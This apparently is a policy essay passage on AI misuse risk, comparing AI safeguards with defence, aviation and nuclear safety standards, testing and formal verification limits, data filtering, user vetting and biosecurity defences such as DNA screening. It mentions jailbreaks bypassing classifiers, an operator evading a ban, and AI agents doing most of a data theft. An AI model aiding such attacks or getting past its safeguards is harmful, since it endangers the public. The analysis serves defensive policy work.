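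A numerical limit would also need rules for estimating the inputs. In the illustration, a company that assumed two attempts a year instead of five would lower its estimated added risk from 50 deaths to 20 without changing its model or its safeguards. If companies chose these figures themselves, the most optimistic company would find the limit easiest to meet. A government could instead supply common estimates of how many people attempt such attacks and how much damage a successful attack would do, and leave each company to measure its own safeguards. Governments could also make better estimates than companies, because they have secret information about attackers that companies cannot see.

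## What a high-assurance guarantee requires, and whether AI safeguards can meet it

No AI law or code described so far sets a limit on the probability of a catastrophe, but engineers in some older fields have worked to such limits for decades. Setting a limit proved much easier than showing that a system met it.

### The Pentagon's risk index

The Orange Book graded computer systems partly by how much evidence supported their security. *Computer Security Requirements* (1985), from the US Department of Defense (DoD) Computer Security Center, gave the department a rule for deciding which grade a system needed for a particular use. The rule uses a risk index, which is normally the rating of the most sensitive data on the machine minus the rating of its least trusted user. Data ratings run from 0 for unclassified material to 7 for Top Secret material in several restricted categories. User ratings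 run from 0 for no clearance to 7 for clearance in several such categories.

Ordinary Top Secret data has a rating of 5, which gives these results:

| Least trusted user's clearance | User rating | Risk index | Minimum grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top Secret | 4 or 5 | 0 | C2 |
| Secret | 3 | 2 | B2 |
| Confidential | 2 | 3 | B3 |
| Sensitive unclassified material only | 1 | 4 | A1 |
| None | 0 | 5 | No grade is enough |

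(A special rule sets the index to 0 for the lower of the two Top Secret clearances.) These grades apply where the military cannot be confident that the application software is free of hidden malicious code. With better control over who writes and changes that software, B3 is enough where the table requires A1, and B2 is enough where it requires B3.

The calculation includes the stakes. Most neighbouring levels are one point apart, but Top Secret data rates two points above Secret data because its loss would cause "exceptionally grave damage" rather than serious damage. For the last row, the DoD Computer Security Center judged that existing technology could not protect Top Secret data from an uncleared user through computer security alone, even with the mathematical proofs that A1 required. Anyone running such a system had to add physical, personnel or administrative protection.

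A public chatbot that could give serious help with a biological weapon resembles the case in that last row, because its developer knows almost nothing about most of its users. The comparison is loose, since the 1985 rule covered stored files and a model can produce dangerous advice that nobody has written down. But it suggests that a developer can reduce the danger without improving its filters, either by removing dangerous knowledge from the model or by giving fewer unknown people access to it.

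### One in a billion

Aviation regulators use probabilities instead of grades. *AC 25.1309-1B*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for makers of large aircraft, covers system failures that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aeroplane. Each type of failure must have a probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less. Failures that would kill or seriously injure a small number of passengers can be up to about a hundred times as likely.

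Even if a critical system has only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing in each hour of flight, the risk adds up across a fleet. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) calculates that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Each aircraft has many critical systems, so a much looser target would make crashes common.

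The FAA also requires that no single failure be able to cause a catastrophe, with only narrow exceptions for failures that are practically impossible. If a manufacturer cannot show that two failures are independent, they count as one. By that standard, two AI classifiers would count as a single safeguard if the same jailbreak could get past both.

The safety standard for nuclear weapons came after alarming accidents. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* describes how an American bomber broke apart over North Carolina in 1961 and released two nuclear bombs. One of them had four safety mechanisms. The break-up and the fall damaged or activated three, and only the fourth, a low-voltage switch, prevented a nuclear explosion. In 1968 Carl Walske, a Defense Department official, limited the probability of accidental detonation from faulty components to one in a billion over a weapon's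 lifetime in normal conditions and one in a million for each accident.

Engineers at Sandia, a US weapons laboratory, could not show statistically that a weapon met these limits, because there had been too few accidents. Burning circuit boards also behaved in ways nobody had expected, so the engineers designed weapons to fail safely. Barriers keep stray electricity away from the detonators. A switch lets power through the barriers only when it receives a complex signal that an accident is extremely unlikely to produce, and it locks permanently if it receives the wrong signal. A part essential for detonation is designed to fail at a lower temperature than the barriers, so a fire disables the weapon before it destroys them.

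The engineers then multiply the failure rates. Two independent sets of protection that each fail once in a thousand accidents would both fail once in a million, and three would all fail once in a billion. But these figures depend heavily on the sets being independent. If one in a hundred of each set's failures comes from a cause that defeats both, two sets together fail about once in 91,000 accidents, which is 11 times the one-in-a-million rate. The new design was also adopted slowly. Weaver reports that in 1990, more than 20 years after Sandia recommended it, only half of American nuclear weapons had it.

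Neither of these numerical standards covers deliberate attack. The FAA tells manufacturers to allow for outside events such as lightning and bird strikes, but its definition of such events excludes sabotage. Walske's limits concern malfunctioning parts. The Pentagon's risk index does deal with hostile people, but it uses grades of evidence instead of probabilities. This is a reason to be cautious about applying a figure from aviation to AI misuse.

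### Gmail and the nuclear hotline

Constant repair can protect a very complicated system from serious attackers. Grosse (2019), Google's former head of security engineering, argues this from experience in *Security at Extreme Scales*. Gmail and related products depended on about two billion lines of code, and spies and thieves had good reasons to break in. Yet Grosse knew of almost no data lost through attacks on the infrastructure itself, as opposed to through stolen passwords or search warrants. Grosse credits constant review, testing and repair, along with a good deal of luck.

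Grosse does not think this is good enough for the computers that carry nuclear orders, where "you don't get a second chance to clean up and try again". Sceptics must be able to verify that those computers are secure, and nobody can verify two billion lines of code. Grosse would therefore build hotlines for national leaders on machines closer to a computer of the late 1970s than to a modern cloud service. These machines would run very little software, and rival governments would inspect the same published code. Such a machine could do very few things, however, and even within nuclear command, Grosse expects the systems that combine sensor data to remain complicated.

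Commercial AI is much more like Gmail than like the hotline. Its value comes from answering almost any question, so its developer cannot simplify it by limiting it to one task. Grosse mentions that a small, secure machine might still run a trained model, because the arithmetic is fairly simple. But reviewers who checked every line of code for that arithmetic would learn very little about what the model would output for a weapon-maker, because that depends on its billions of weights.

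### Why testing cannot reach such figures

Suppose a system gets through *n* independent trials without a failure. If its true chance of failing in each trial is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that the record leaves reasonably plausible:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, a tester would have to run it for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need about 340 years.

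Two papers published in 1993 made this problem well known. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* also considered whether engineers could establish the required reliability sooner by fixing bugs as they found them and extrapolating the improvement. It fitted such a trend to six programs from an earlier experiment. To reach one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, the programs would have needed between 9 and 58 repairs, and the last bug alone would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear.

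Littlewood and Strigini explain that common bugs show up early, so the ones that remain are rare, and removing each one improves the program less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so the tester has to start collecting evidence again. If all we know about a program is that it has run for 1,000 hours without failing, we should give it only even odds of lasting another 1,000.

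A company's record with earlier products gives only limited assurance about the next one. Under Laplace's rule of succession, someone who starts with no opinion and sees ten successful products out of ten should still expect the next to fail with a probability of 1/12. That estimate assumes the new product closely resembles the old ones, which is doubtful for a much more capable AI model.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs. A system that receives one a day could be tested in 16 months if each test took a tenth of a second. AI filters partly fit this description, because a developer can automatically test them on far more dangerous requests than real attackers are likely to send. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed 20 years later that cheap computing had made long tests more feasible. Their main doubts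 were now whether the tests were realistic and whether the software marking the results could be trusted. For an AI model, something has to judge whether each of several million answers would really help somebody build a weapon.

The failure rate a developer needs to demonstrate also depends heavily on what counts as a trial. If a model answers a billion requests a day, a failure rate of one in a billion means one failure a day on average. To keep the chance of any failure below one in 5,000 a year, the rate would have to be below about one in 1.8 quadrillion requests. To show this with ordinary traffic, a developer would need 15,000 years of it without a failure.

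But most requests come from people with no interest in weapons, so it makes more sense to count attempted attacks than requests. The illustration used for the misuse safety case has five attempts a year, and an unprotected model raises each attacker's chance of success from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. To keep the added risk below one in 5,000 a year, the safeguards could fail for about one attacker in 22. About 68 realistic test attempts without a failure would be enough evidence of this, and a well-funded company could afford to run them. The required assurance is modest only because the other steps in an attack are assumed to stop 999 attackers in 1,000 even when the model helps freely. If the model raised the chance of success to one in ten, the safeguards could fail for only about one attacker in 2,500, and the developer would need about 7,500 test attempts without a failure, each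 lasting weeks.

Both calculations assume that testers resemble attackers and that attempts are independent, which is hard to guarantee. Suppose one in a billion possible prompts gets past a filter. A million random tests would have a 99.9 per cent chance of finding none of these prompts, but an attacker who finds one can reuse and share it. Skilled testers help because they search deliberately, but the result then depends on their skill, and no formula gives the chance that a more skilled attacker exists. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

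### Proofs of safety for AI

Dalrymple and 16 co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, conclude that testing will never provide enough confidence for the most dangerous systems. They compare AI to bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and a better theory of structures later cut the rate below 0.4 per cent a decade.

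Dalrymple and colleagues propose an alternative with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions would affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the system's behaviour will meet the specification if the world model is right. For a system that designs new drugs, for instance, the specification might set a maximum toxicity, the world model would predict each molecule's toxicity, and the verifier would have to prove that the system never proposes a molecule above the limit. Where a complete proof is impossible, they would accept a proven upper limit on the probability of failure.

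A proof has an advantage over a low failure rate because risk does not build up in the same way with use. Littlewood and Strigini suggest treating verification as evidence that a program may be perfect in some respect. If there is a 99 per cent chance that a program has no fault of a certain kind, the chance that such a fault ever causes a failure is at most 1 per cent, however long the program runs.

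However, a proof covers only the mathematical description of the world, which may be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the world model has at most a chance *ε* of being wrong at each step, a system with a perfect proof is safe over *n* steps with a probability of at least (1 − *ε*)^*n*. With an error rate of one in 1,000 and 100 steps, the proof guarantees only about a 90 per cent chance of safety. They argue that every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least makes them explicit. This lets critics challenge each assumption, though any of them could still be false.

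For misuse, the specification is the bigger obstacle. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that specifications become harder to write as AI systems take on more general work. They give the example of a rule that a chatbot must never give "harmful" advice. A robust version would need a very detailed world model, because whether advice does harm can depend on many facts about the world. A rule against advice that the model believes to be harmful would require a reliable way to read its beliefs. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

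A developer can write narrower rules, but attackers can get around them. A short program could provably stop a model from printing any genetic sequence on a fixed list, but an attacker could still ask for the sequence in code, in pieces, or as changes to a harmless one. At the other extreme, it is easy to prove that a model that answers nothing gives no help with weapons. Developers want a rule between these extremes, where the same explanation of how a virus infects cells may go to a vaccine researcher or to a murderer.

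Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that no amount of effort will overcome the limits of formal verification soon. Engineers proved that the software on NASA's Perseverance lander was free of certain internal errors, but not that the lander would reach the surface of Mars safely. One analysis Dickson cites attributes only about 20 per cent of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software. Biology is even harder. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, makes a similar point in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. One proposal would require proof that whatever a DNA synthesis machine makes is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this would take something like a thousand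 years of progress in microbiology.

Dickson's argument is strongest against the idea of proving that an arbitrary sequence or answer is harmless. A reader of the essay objected in a comment that some of the proposals were much narrower, such as a synthesis machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Such a proof would be useful even though it would not cover new pathogens, because an attacker who lacks the skill to design one would have to copy a known one.

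Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* claims more generally that any specification of an ambiguous outside concept like "harm" must be incomplete. An incomplete rule can still prevent a great deal of harm, as most laws do. But it cannot support a claim that the system gives no help with weapons, because an attacker will look for the cases it leaves out.

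### What AI-written proofs change

The objection that proofs take too long has become much weaker. In the 1980s, trained specialists on one project verified a few lines of code a day. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, later took about 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, sometimes after repairing bugs it had found. One proof shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for a certain type of chip cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

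In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that there were no examples yet. There are now quite a few. The commercial argument against the A1 systems was that they were out of date by the time anyone had finished checking them. If verification becomes cheap and routine, that argument will no longer apply to much ordinary software.

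AI companies could use such proofs for the software around their models. A company could try to prove that no request reaches the model without passing through the classifier, because that is a precise rule about software. Anthropic's systems did not meet this rule for about a year, when its biology classifiers did not run on conversations with its contractors. The proof would have to cover every cloud service and every setting employees could change, but it would not require a definition of harm. Companies could also verify the programs that control who may copy a model's weights. They could make the service refuse to answer whenever a classifier stops responding, as a nuclear weapon's switch locks when it receives the wrong signal.

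None of this would show that the classifier detects a request for help with a weapon. Its output depends on its weights, and Hatfield-Dodds considers even a model with a few billion of them far too large for verification tools. Better tools may eventually raise that limit, but someone would still have to specify what to prove, and producing more proofs faster does not provide that specification. A company that advertised its AI service as formally verified might therefore be telling the truth about the software that controls access to the model, while knowing little more than before about the answers the model gives.

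### Removing the knowledge

Developers can filter certain material out of the training data to try to make a model unable to give dangerous answers, instead of forbidding them. A jailbreak gets a model to output information it would otherwise withhold, so it should achieve much less if the model was never trained on that information. Filtering resembles the part of a nuclear weapon that melts before the barriers do, because both remove something the harm depends on. Filtering is also one of the few protections that can survive when someone downloads an open-weight model and removes the other safeguards.

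The evidence is encouraging but limited. Filtering worked well in the AI Security Institute's 2026 tests on protein models, but further training might undo its effects. An attacker would need suitable data, some computing power and the skill to use them. Those requirements would stop some novices but probably not a state laboratory. Protein models are also much narrower than chatbots, which learn from an enormous range of text and might infer a missing fact from the ones that remain.

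Users can also supply the missing knowledge themselves, by pasting a scientific paper into the conversation or letting the model search the internet. The model's general reasoning ability may then be enough to explain the material and correct mistakes in the user's plan. Filtering therefore protects best against people who do not know what to look for.

Choosing what to remove again requires defining harm, although a rough definition is more acceptable here than in a proof. Recipes for known weapons are easy to give up, since few honest users need them. But in the laboratory trial with novices, the core tasks were ordinary techniques such as growing cells. Removing everything that helps with those techniques would damage medical research, while leaving it in would preserve much of the help that a novice would want. Removal would also be harder to reverse. Anthropic could loosen Fable 5's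 biology safeguards by retraining a classifier, but putting missing biology back into a large model would be slower and more expensive.

Filtering training data gives stronger assurance than training a model to refuse. Testers can measure that assurance by checking how much extra training or outside material it takes to restore the missing ability. The result shows how much effort an attacker needs, but it can't guarantee that the attacker will fail. The developer would also need to repeat the test as training methods improve, and could do nothing about a bad result if the model's weights were already public.

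### Vetting the users

The Pentagon's table shows how much the choice of users can matter. No grade of computer was good enough for Top Secret data if it had uncleared users. If every user had a Top Secret clearance, a C2 system was enough, even though it came without any mathematical proof.

AI developers can apply the same idea by limiting the most advanced biological help to approved scientists, as Greenblatt and Anthropic have both proposed. The benefit could be large. At the very rough rate used earlier, one attack per five million person-years among people able to carry one out, 20,000 approved scientists would produce one attack every 250 years. Most of them would also already have much of the necessary skill, so the model would add less to the danger they pose.

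But vetting often failed in practice in 2026. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly enough to keep Fable 5 open in June, and the operator of the platform in the chikungunya case got around a ban within days. A clearance system depends on reliably checking that the person using the model is the person it cleared.

Honest researchers bear much of the burden. Fable 5 still diverts subjects such as virology and toxicology to a weaker model, and these are the subjects that people developing vaccines and antidotes need most. Approved access would help scientists at well-known universities, but students, independent researchers and laboratories in poorer countries would find it harder to prove who they are and what they intend. Some would have to wait during an outbreak, when delay is most harmful.

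Approved users can also be dangerous. If the FBI was right about the anthrax letters, a trusted scientist at an army laboratory sent them. Developers would still need to monitor approved users, ideally with reviewers who understand the research and can question a sudden change in a user's research topic.

Multiplying the failure rates of these protections, as nuclear engineers do with theirs, overstates their combined strength if an attacker who gets past one is likely to get past the others. If vetting, filtered training data and classifiers each stopped 99 attackers in 100, and their failures were independent, only one attacker in a million would get past all three. But a state scientist might have genuine credentials, already know the facts that the developer removed, and phrase every request as legitimate research. If one attacker in 1,000 fits that description, at least one in 1,000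 gets through, about a thousand times as many as the multiplication predicts.

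## Whether society could absorb AI misuse and adapt to it

Even a good combination of vetting, filtering and classifiers lets some attackers through, and it has no effect on other developers' models. Some researchers therefore want to focus most of the effort on the companies that sell biological materials, the computers that hackers attack, and the laboratories and hospitals that would deal with an outbreak. Their goal is resilience, society's capacity to withstand, respond to and recover from harm after prevention has failed.

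### The case for defending downstream of the model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make this case at length in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They begin by arguing that a model often lacks the facts it needs to tell whether a request is harmful, a weakness of refusals that they think better training won't fix. A thief who wants an employee's password might ask a model to summarise the employee's public posts and then write a persuasive email. Each request is harmless by itself, and a marketing department might make the same ones. If a developer blocks these requests to avoid helping thieves, it also loses honest customers.

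Email filters, browser warnings and staff training avoid this dilemma because they act on the attack itself, whether the thief used a hosted model, an open-weight one or no AI at all. Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to biology. Information about biological weapons is already online, so they consider bioterrorism no more an AI risk than an internet risk, and they would stop attackers when they try to buy what they need.

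They also oppose nonproliferation, their term for policies that limit how many people can get powerful AI. The techniques for building models are widely known and the costs keep falling, so enforcement would have to become steadily more intrusive. A society that relied on nonproliferation would also be brittle, because there might be few other defences if someone stole a model's weights or jailbroke it. And if most services ran on a handful of approved models, one flaw would expose them all, much as flaws in Microsoft Windows let worms spread widely in the 2000s.

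The journalist Derek Thompson praised the essay but asked what would follow if it was wrong (Thompson, 2026, *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*). Narayanan and Kapoor answered the same year in a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They say Thompson agrees that AI will change the job market slowly but is much more worried about its dangers, because models develop abilities that even their makers did not expect. Thompson thinks this could justify extraordinary government action, such as banning the sale of some models.

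In their reply, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that slow adoption offers no protection against misuse, since an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before using AI. Their case depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. When the internet was new, 15-year-olds could take down major shopping sites, and worms did billions of dollars of damage. Companies responded by paying people to report flaws, testing software automatically and getting better at patching, and governments did not restrict computers. Free tools that find flaws on a scale no human could match have existed for years, and defenders have made good use of them.

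They also argue that extraordinary measures are burdensome and hard to limit. Nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and it was enforceable only because enriched uranium is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, and they estimate that restrictions on the best models gain a few months at most. The US government once tried to restrict encryption software because criminals might use it, but it later gave up, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

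This argument is strongest for cybercrime, where defenders can learn from daily attacks, and weaker for biology. The existing kinds of defence against bioterrorism will also work against AI-assisted bioterrorism, but the current amount may not be enough. A check that misses one in five dangerous orders might be good enough if someone places such an order once a decade, but not if hundreds of people do.

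### The months before a capability spreads

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner reaches a similar conclusion while accepting most of the case for alarm. She agrees that AI could make massively harmful attacks much easier, that some people will attempt them, and that a single success could kill millions. But she doesn't think governments can permanently keep the necessary ability from people who would misuse it.

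The most advanced models cost more to train each year, but matching an older model's abilities gets cheaper. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, which cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. A government can watch the few companies that build the most advanced models, but to keep terrorists from getting a particular ability, it would have to watch more and more people as that ability became cheaper. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year, until the authorities have to monitor anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

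Toner would instead use what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between the first models with a dangerous ability and when almost anyone can get it. During that time, defenders know what is coming and can prepare. Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the release of open-weight versions and by testing their models so that the warning comes sooner. For models that help novices make known pathogens, Toner judged that the buffer had already started, because OpenAI had reported in early 2025 that its models were close to giving such help.

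Events in 2026 showed how society can adapt to AI misuse in software. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with powerful cybersecurity abilities, and gave some companies early access. Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks and others used it to find and patch flaws before attackers could exploit them. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, think a few weeks' lead may have been enough for these defenders. They warn that biology will be different because vaccines, stockpiles and disease surveillance take far longer to build.

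Toner acknowledges that the buffer may be very short, or that a new technique may suddenly make models people have already downloaded much better at hacking. If several new threats arrived within a few years, Toner writes, "I don't particularly like our chances."

### Avoiding, defending and remedying

Bernardi and colleagues sort defenses by where they act along a five-step path to harm: someone develops an AI capability, it spreads, someone tries to use it to do harm, the attempt causes initial harm, and wider damage follows. Safeguards on models act on the first two steps, while adaptation assumes those steps have happened and acts on the last three.

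Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or riskier, defence makes it less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage if it does. Against the email thief, a company can hide its employees' addresses, train them to recognise fraud, and keep false documents on its servers so that a stolen collection is less useful. If each of these three measures halved the remaining harm, an eighth of the original harm would be left.

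The real figure would be worse if the measures tended to fail together, but this is less likely than with two similar classifiers because downstream defences work in such different ways. A face mask, for example, works just as well when a prompt has got past a model's safeguards. Preparation may also discourage attackers, who have less reason to spend years on a weapon that will probably do little harm. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) attributes this point to a report on AI-enabled biological weapons by the research organisation RAND. RAND's nine measures include controls on access to dangerous data as well as preparation for an outbreak.

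For a deliberate pandemic, avoidance includes checking who buys synthetic DNA. Defence means detecting and slowing the outbreak, and remedy means treating and vaccinating people.

### Checking orders for DNA

Laboratories routinely order custom DNA from specialist companies, and some have machines that make it on site. A supplier can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. These checks give defenders a second chance to catch an attacker whom an AI model has already helped.

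AI can weaken DNA screening, which looks for sequences similar to those of known toxins and viruses. A gene carries the instructions for a protein, a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape. Protein design tools can change much of the chain while keeping roughly the same shape, so the gene for the new version may no longer resemble the original. In a *Science* study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) used free design software to create thousands of such variants of dangerous proteins, and the screening tools could not detect them reliably.

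Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* describes how a team told the people responsible for screening about the threat before it told the public. The team worked quietly on a patch for ten months, then distributed it to DNA companies around the world. The patched tools caught an average of 97 per cent of the variants most likely to work and missed about 3 per cent. The team used computers to judge which variants were likely to work and did not make any toxins.

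Screening works much better if suppliers report suspicious orders than if they simply decline them. At the average tool's 3 per cent miss rate, someone who ordered 50 variants would have a 78 per cent chance of getting at least one through if misses were independent, but would almost certainly set off an alarm as well.

In a follow-up, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) tested whether cutting the redesigned genes into pieces would hide them. They divided the genes for 5,505 proteins into about 700,000 fragments. Two of the four patched tools worked well on fragments as short as 50 nucleotides (the chemical letters of DNA), and newer versions of the other two did better than before. Detection fell as the fragments became less similar to the originals. Current design tools mostly cannot produce working proteins different enough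 to escape detection, but if that changes, the existing screening software will stop being effective. Software that screens sequences by predicted function rather than similarity is not yet ready for use.

For now, unscreened orders are a much larger gap. Experts estimate that about 20 per cent of synthetic DNA orders go unscreened, according to ARI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026). A policy the White House issued on 5 November 2026 should reduce this share. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that researchers with federal life sciences funding will have to buy from certified suppliers, which must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides and verify their customers. New DNA-making machines will have to block any job that an approved screener has not authorised. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up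 to five years.

The policy does not cover privately funded buyers, and it takes full effect only in October 2027. Wang (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* ("New US rules on synthetic DNA") that Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, worries that an attacker could order short pieces of DNA from several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University adds that many older machines are already in use, and that people can alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch.

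In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) say they want the industry to meet the goals set out in the Institute for Progress' *How to secure the DNA supply chain* by 2030. More than 80 per cent of suppliers would screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent would recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80 per cent screened and nine in ten of those caught a dangerous order, an attacker who chose a supplier at random would still have a 28 per cent chance of success. An attacker who knew which suppliers were careless would have a much higher chance, so the plan also calls for keeping attackers uncertain about which ones are.

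### Stopping an outbreak

If an attacker releases a contagious pathogen and infections double every four days, detecting the outbreak four weeks sooner means there are 1/128 as many infections to contain. Doctors often discover a new disease only after enough patients arrive with similar, unusual symptoms. Laboratories can look for it earlier by testing sewage, but most routine tests detect only known pathogens. Sequencing all the genetic material in a sample can reveal an unfamiliar one, but it costs more. An attacker could also make the response harder by releasing the pathogen in several cities at once.

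Masks and clean air can help before anyone has identified the pathogen, although clean air does little against diseases that spread mainly by touch or through water. At the start of an outbreak of a disease like COVID-19, each infected person might infect three others. If masks reduced transmission by 45 per cent and cleaner air reduced the rest by 40 per cent, that number would fall to 0.99, and the outbreak would slowly shrink. For a disease roughly as contagious as measles, the same measures would lower the number from 12 to about four, so the outbreak would still grow.

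Protective equipment helps only if people have it, and in March 2020 the US national stockpile held about 12 million usable N95 respirators, which filter out at least 95 per cent of airborne particles. Officials thought a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion in a year. Ventilation, filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light protect people without anyone having to remember to wear something. ASHRAE, an American engineering society, published a standard for controlling airborne infection in buildings in 2023, but owners would still have to install the equipment, and refitting a country's schools, offices and hospitals would take years.

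A vaccine against a new virus can take months or years to reach people. Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain began vaccinating the public about 11 months later, in December. Moderna had designed its vaccine within days, so faster design would have saved little time. Testing and manufacturing caused most of the delay. Distribution took longer still, and by the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. Governments and vaccine developers have since set a goal of having a vaccine ready within 100 days, but they may not always be able to meet it. The COVID-19 vaccines came quickly partly because researchers already knew a good deal about coronaviruses, whereas decades of work on HIV had produced no vaccine.

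### What recovery from COVID-19 cost

COVID-19 killed more than 20 million people, directly and indirectly. It was still a recoverable harm in the broad sense, because schools and businesses reopened, governments survived, and most economies grew again.

This shows that society can survive a terrible pandemic, but it is little help in deciding how much risk of one is acceptable. Twenty million deaths is 200 times the toll assumed for a successful attack in the misuse safety case's illustration. Anyone who argues that AI misuse is tolerable because society would recover has to explain why the people who would die should accept that risk. Hospitals can defend their use of ordinary software by pointing out that patients would also die without it. An AI developer would need a similar argument for each dangerous ability it releases, and a chatbot may be useful without all of those abilities.

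COVID-19 was also mild compared with some diseases. It killed less than about 1 per cent of those it infected, mostly older people, so enough nurses, farmers and power station workers stayed healthy to keep essential services going. A pathogen that killed a tenth of those it infected, including many people of working age, might cause enough deaths or fear to make these services fail. Recovery from COVID-19 is therefore weak evidence that society would recover from something much worse.

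### Whether small failures give warning

Resilience is easier to build if people see the danger coming. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (Windows on Theory, 2025), the computer scientist Boaz Barak stresses learning from real use. He thinks detection matters more than refusal because it lets developers discover new risks before they cause large-scale damage. If AI is heading for a disaster, he expects the harm to grow over time and people to see many bad outcomes before the worst one.

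The reply is that frequent small failures do not limit the size of the largest. As safeguards improve, catastrophes may become rarer without becoming smaller. If event sizes follow a heavy-tailed distribution with exponent *k*, the chance that the next record-breaking event is at least *r* times as large as the old record is *r*^−*k*. With the exponent of 1.4 for terrorism, the next record-breaking attack has about a 4 per cent chance of being at least ten times as deadly as the last. With an exponent of 0.7, the chance is 20 per cent. On this evidence, most records rise gradually, but a few far exceed the previous one. The formula assumes that the same kind of attack continues, but a first successful engineered epidemic would be a new kind.

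Failed attempts could still provide a warning. If each attempt at a biological attack had a one-in-1,000 chance of success, as with the unprotected model in the earlier illustration, and the police discovered one in ten of the failures, there would be only a 1 per cent chance that the first success came before the first discovered failure. If AI raised each attempt's chance of success to one in ten, that figure would rise to 53 per cent. So as models become more useful to attackers, a warning becomes less likely to come before the first successful attack.

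The incidents of 2025 and 2026 fit Barak's view better in cybersecurity than in biology. In cybersecurity, AI agents progressed to doing nearly all the work in the theft of data from about 200 companies, and the developer of Mythos could show defenders what was coming. The damage grew in public view, and people could respond. In biology, the main evidence is the five cases in which scientists used Claude for worrying research. No one is known to have died, and the warning came from Anthropic's monitoring of its own users. That warning is useful, but it doesn't reveal how close any of the work came to a weapon, and nobody would get even that much information from an open-weight model.

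Even when society can learn from failures, it may learn too slowly. Barak points out that commercial aviation now has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, but took 50 years to cut its death rate roughly a hundredfold. That is an improvement of about 9 per cent a year. He writes that we do not have 50 years to make similar progress with AI.

### Time, speed and money

The most obvious objection to relying on resilience is that building it takes too long. The AI Security Institute estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cybersecurity, which is roughly how long society would have to adapt.

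| Adaptation | Time it took |
|---|---|
| Patching important software with early access to Mythos | Perhaps a few weeks |
| Patching DNA screening against AI-designed toxins | 10 months |
| Starting public vaccination against COVID-19 after the genome was available | 11 months |
| Moving from voluntary US guidance on DNA screening to a policy with penalties | 16 years |

Only the software repairs fit within seven months. The history of DNA screening is especially discouraging. Scientists synthesised poliovirus in 2002, and *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes the American response since then as a series of reactive steps. Edward You, a former FBI agent who worked on the voluntary 2010 guidance, writes in *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) that the guidance's basic approach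 still stands. The White House issued the new screening policy 15 months after its own deadline.

Toner would reply that defenders can start preparing earlier. A developer's tests can give them more than seven months if the tests show that a dangerous ability is coming before any model fully has it. OpenAI's report in early 2025 gave such a warning. But the new DNA policy will take full effect more than two and a half years after that report, so better forecasts help only if governments act on them.

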